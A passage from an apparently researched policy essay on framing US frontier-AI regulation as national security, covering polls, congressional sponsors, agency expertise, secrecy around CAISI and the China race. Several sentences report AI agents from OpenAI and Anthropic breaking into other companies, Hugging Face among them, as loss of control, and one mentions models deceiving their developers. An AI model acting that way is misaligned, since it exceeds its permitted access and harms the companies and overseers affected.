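|---|---|---|---|
| Federal national-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | 65% | 56% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |

The security version was more popular among Republicans than among Democrats, but less popular than the safety version in both parties. The comparison is imperfect because the institute worded the questions differently, and some Republicans might have disliked the word "federal" more than they liked "national security". The respondents also came from opt-in online panels. Still, the poll is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republican voters will accept testing only if it is about security.

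Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to a message as they heard it. The July message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risk much more believable.

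The successful story was about an AI getting out of control, a danger that Romney's bill left out. But the groups were small and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not account for all of the improvement. Participants had also supported all six proposed policies in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Arguments about China can also weaken support for limits on AI. America's New Majority Project, a polling project, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it, but support for limits softened when people considered that China might take the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters still chose stricter rules when the question mentioned that risk, though Republicans were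 more resistant. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

Public opposition can't be keeping binding duties out of the law when majorities this large support them. Better wording might help persuade the few dozen members who control committees and negotiations, but these polls didn't include them.

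### Republican votes and expert agencies

Supporters of the security framing argue that it attracts Republicans who distrust regulation. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2026, makes a version of this argument. It cites the group's poll, in which Republican voters strongly supported national security testing of advanced AI, and says these voters agreed with Trump's statements on the need for safeguards. The same voters also supported independent audits and more oversight of large technology companies, so the poll doesn't show that the security label won them over.

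The record in Congress doesn't show how many Republican votes a security framing would win either, because neither chamber has held a separate floor vote on a bill with binding duties for frontier developers. A bill doesn't need that framing to attract Republican sponsors. Hawley and Blackburn sponsored a bill that covers civil liberties and jobs, and three of the FRONTIER Act's first six sponsors were Republicans.

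Security arguments also divide the party. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in June that the pro-AI movement was splitting over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy. A sponsor who argues for a testing rule on security grounds would also have to answer Sacks's security objection.

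The argument about agencies is stronger. The NSA knows how foreign spies steal secrets, and the Energy Department's laboratories know about nuclear weapons. A general AI regulator would have to hire people with this expertise from those agencies or from industry. The agencies also already have budgets and staff with security clearances, which the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would lack. Their expertise is less obviously useful for judging whether a model is deceiving its developer, which may require researchers like those at CAISI or the AI companies.

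### A shorter list of dangers

A security framing can leave out dangers that don't come from an enemy, such as loss of control. MIRI raised this objection to the April 2024 framework, and S.5616 kept the same narrow scope. The omission looks much more serious after July 2026, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies without a terrorist using them.

The security framing didn't require a short list, since H.R. 9363 is also a security bill and leaves room for tests of loss of control. The senators could answer that they had to accept a short list to get a power to stop releases. The security bill with the strongest powers does have the narrowest limits, which suggests that its sponsors worried about what companies would say as much as about keeping the bill about security.

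### Secrecy

Moving AI oversight to security agencies makes that oversight harder for outsiders to check. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the June 2026 order puts the most important judgments about AI in an agency built around secrecy, where outsiders can't contest them. A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and other reports said officials had told it to stop publishing its model evaluations.

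Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who had sponsored the biosecurity bills of 2023, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. In August the California Democrat Ro Khanna asked for the reasons behind the restrictions and complained that CAISI wouldn't publish its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content, at a time when Chinese models were improving (Khanna, 2026).

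Budd's letter is a good argument that national security does not always require secrecy. CAISI had published the weaknesses it found in DeepSeek's models, which helped American companies avoid them. Some details must stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, but the government can announce that a model has a dangerous ability without explaining how to use it.

A columnist at Semafor offered a different defense after the White House said it wouldn't publish its framework for evaluating models. He acknowledged that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or drugs, but thought the government wasn't hiding much because it hadn't yet worked out how to evaluate these systems. That may well be true, but it's also a reason to let outside researchers see the drafts, since they could help.

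### A race with China

The broadest objection to security framing is that it prevents regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) holds that when politicians treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation" and turn policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that talk of an arms race leads people to accept weaker limits on risk, which makes the country less secure.

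*Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on federal policy documents and traditional and social media, gives some support to this view. It found that ethical concerns got a lot of attention in American AI policy, but that policymakers partly absorbed them into concerns about economic innovation and geopolitical competition. It doesn't show that those ethical concerns would have led to legislation if China had not been part of the debate.

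The objection applies to one kind of security argument, the race with China, which Thierer, Sacks and the supporters of preemption used to oppose restrictions on American companies. Romney's group cited the threat of bioweapons when it proposed prison terms, and that threat is the same whether China is ahead or behind. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, the toughest action any American official took against a frontier model, also rested on national security.

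So security arguments don't always prevent regulation, but they have been much better at justifying executive action than at passing binding duties through Congress.
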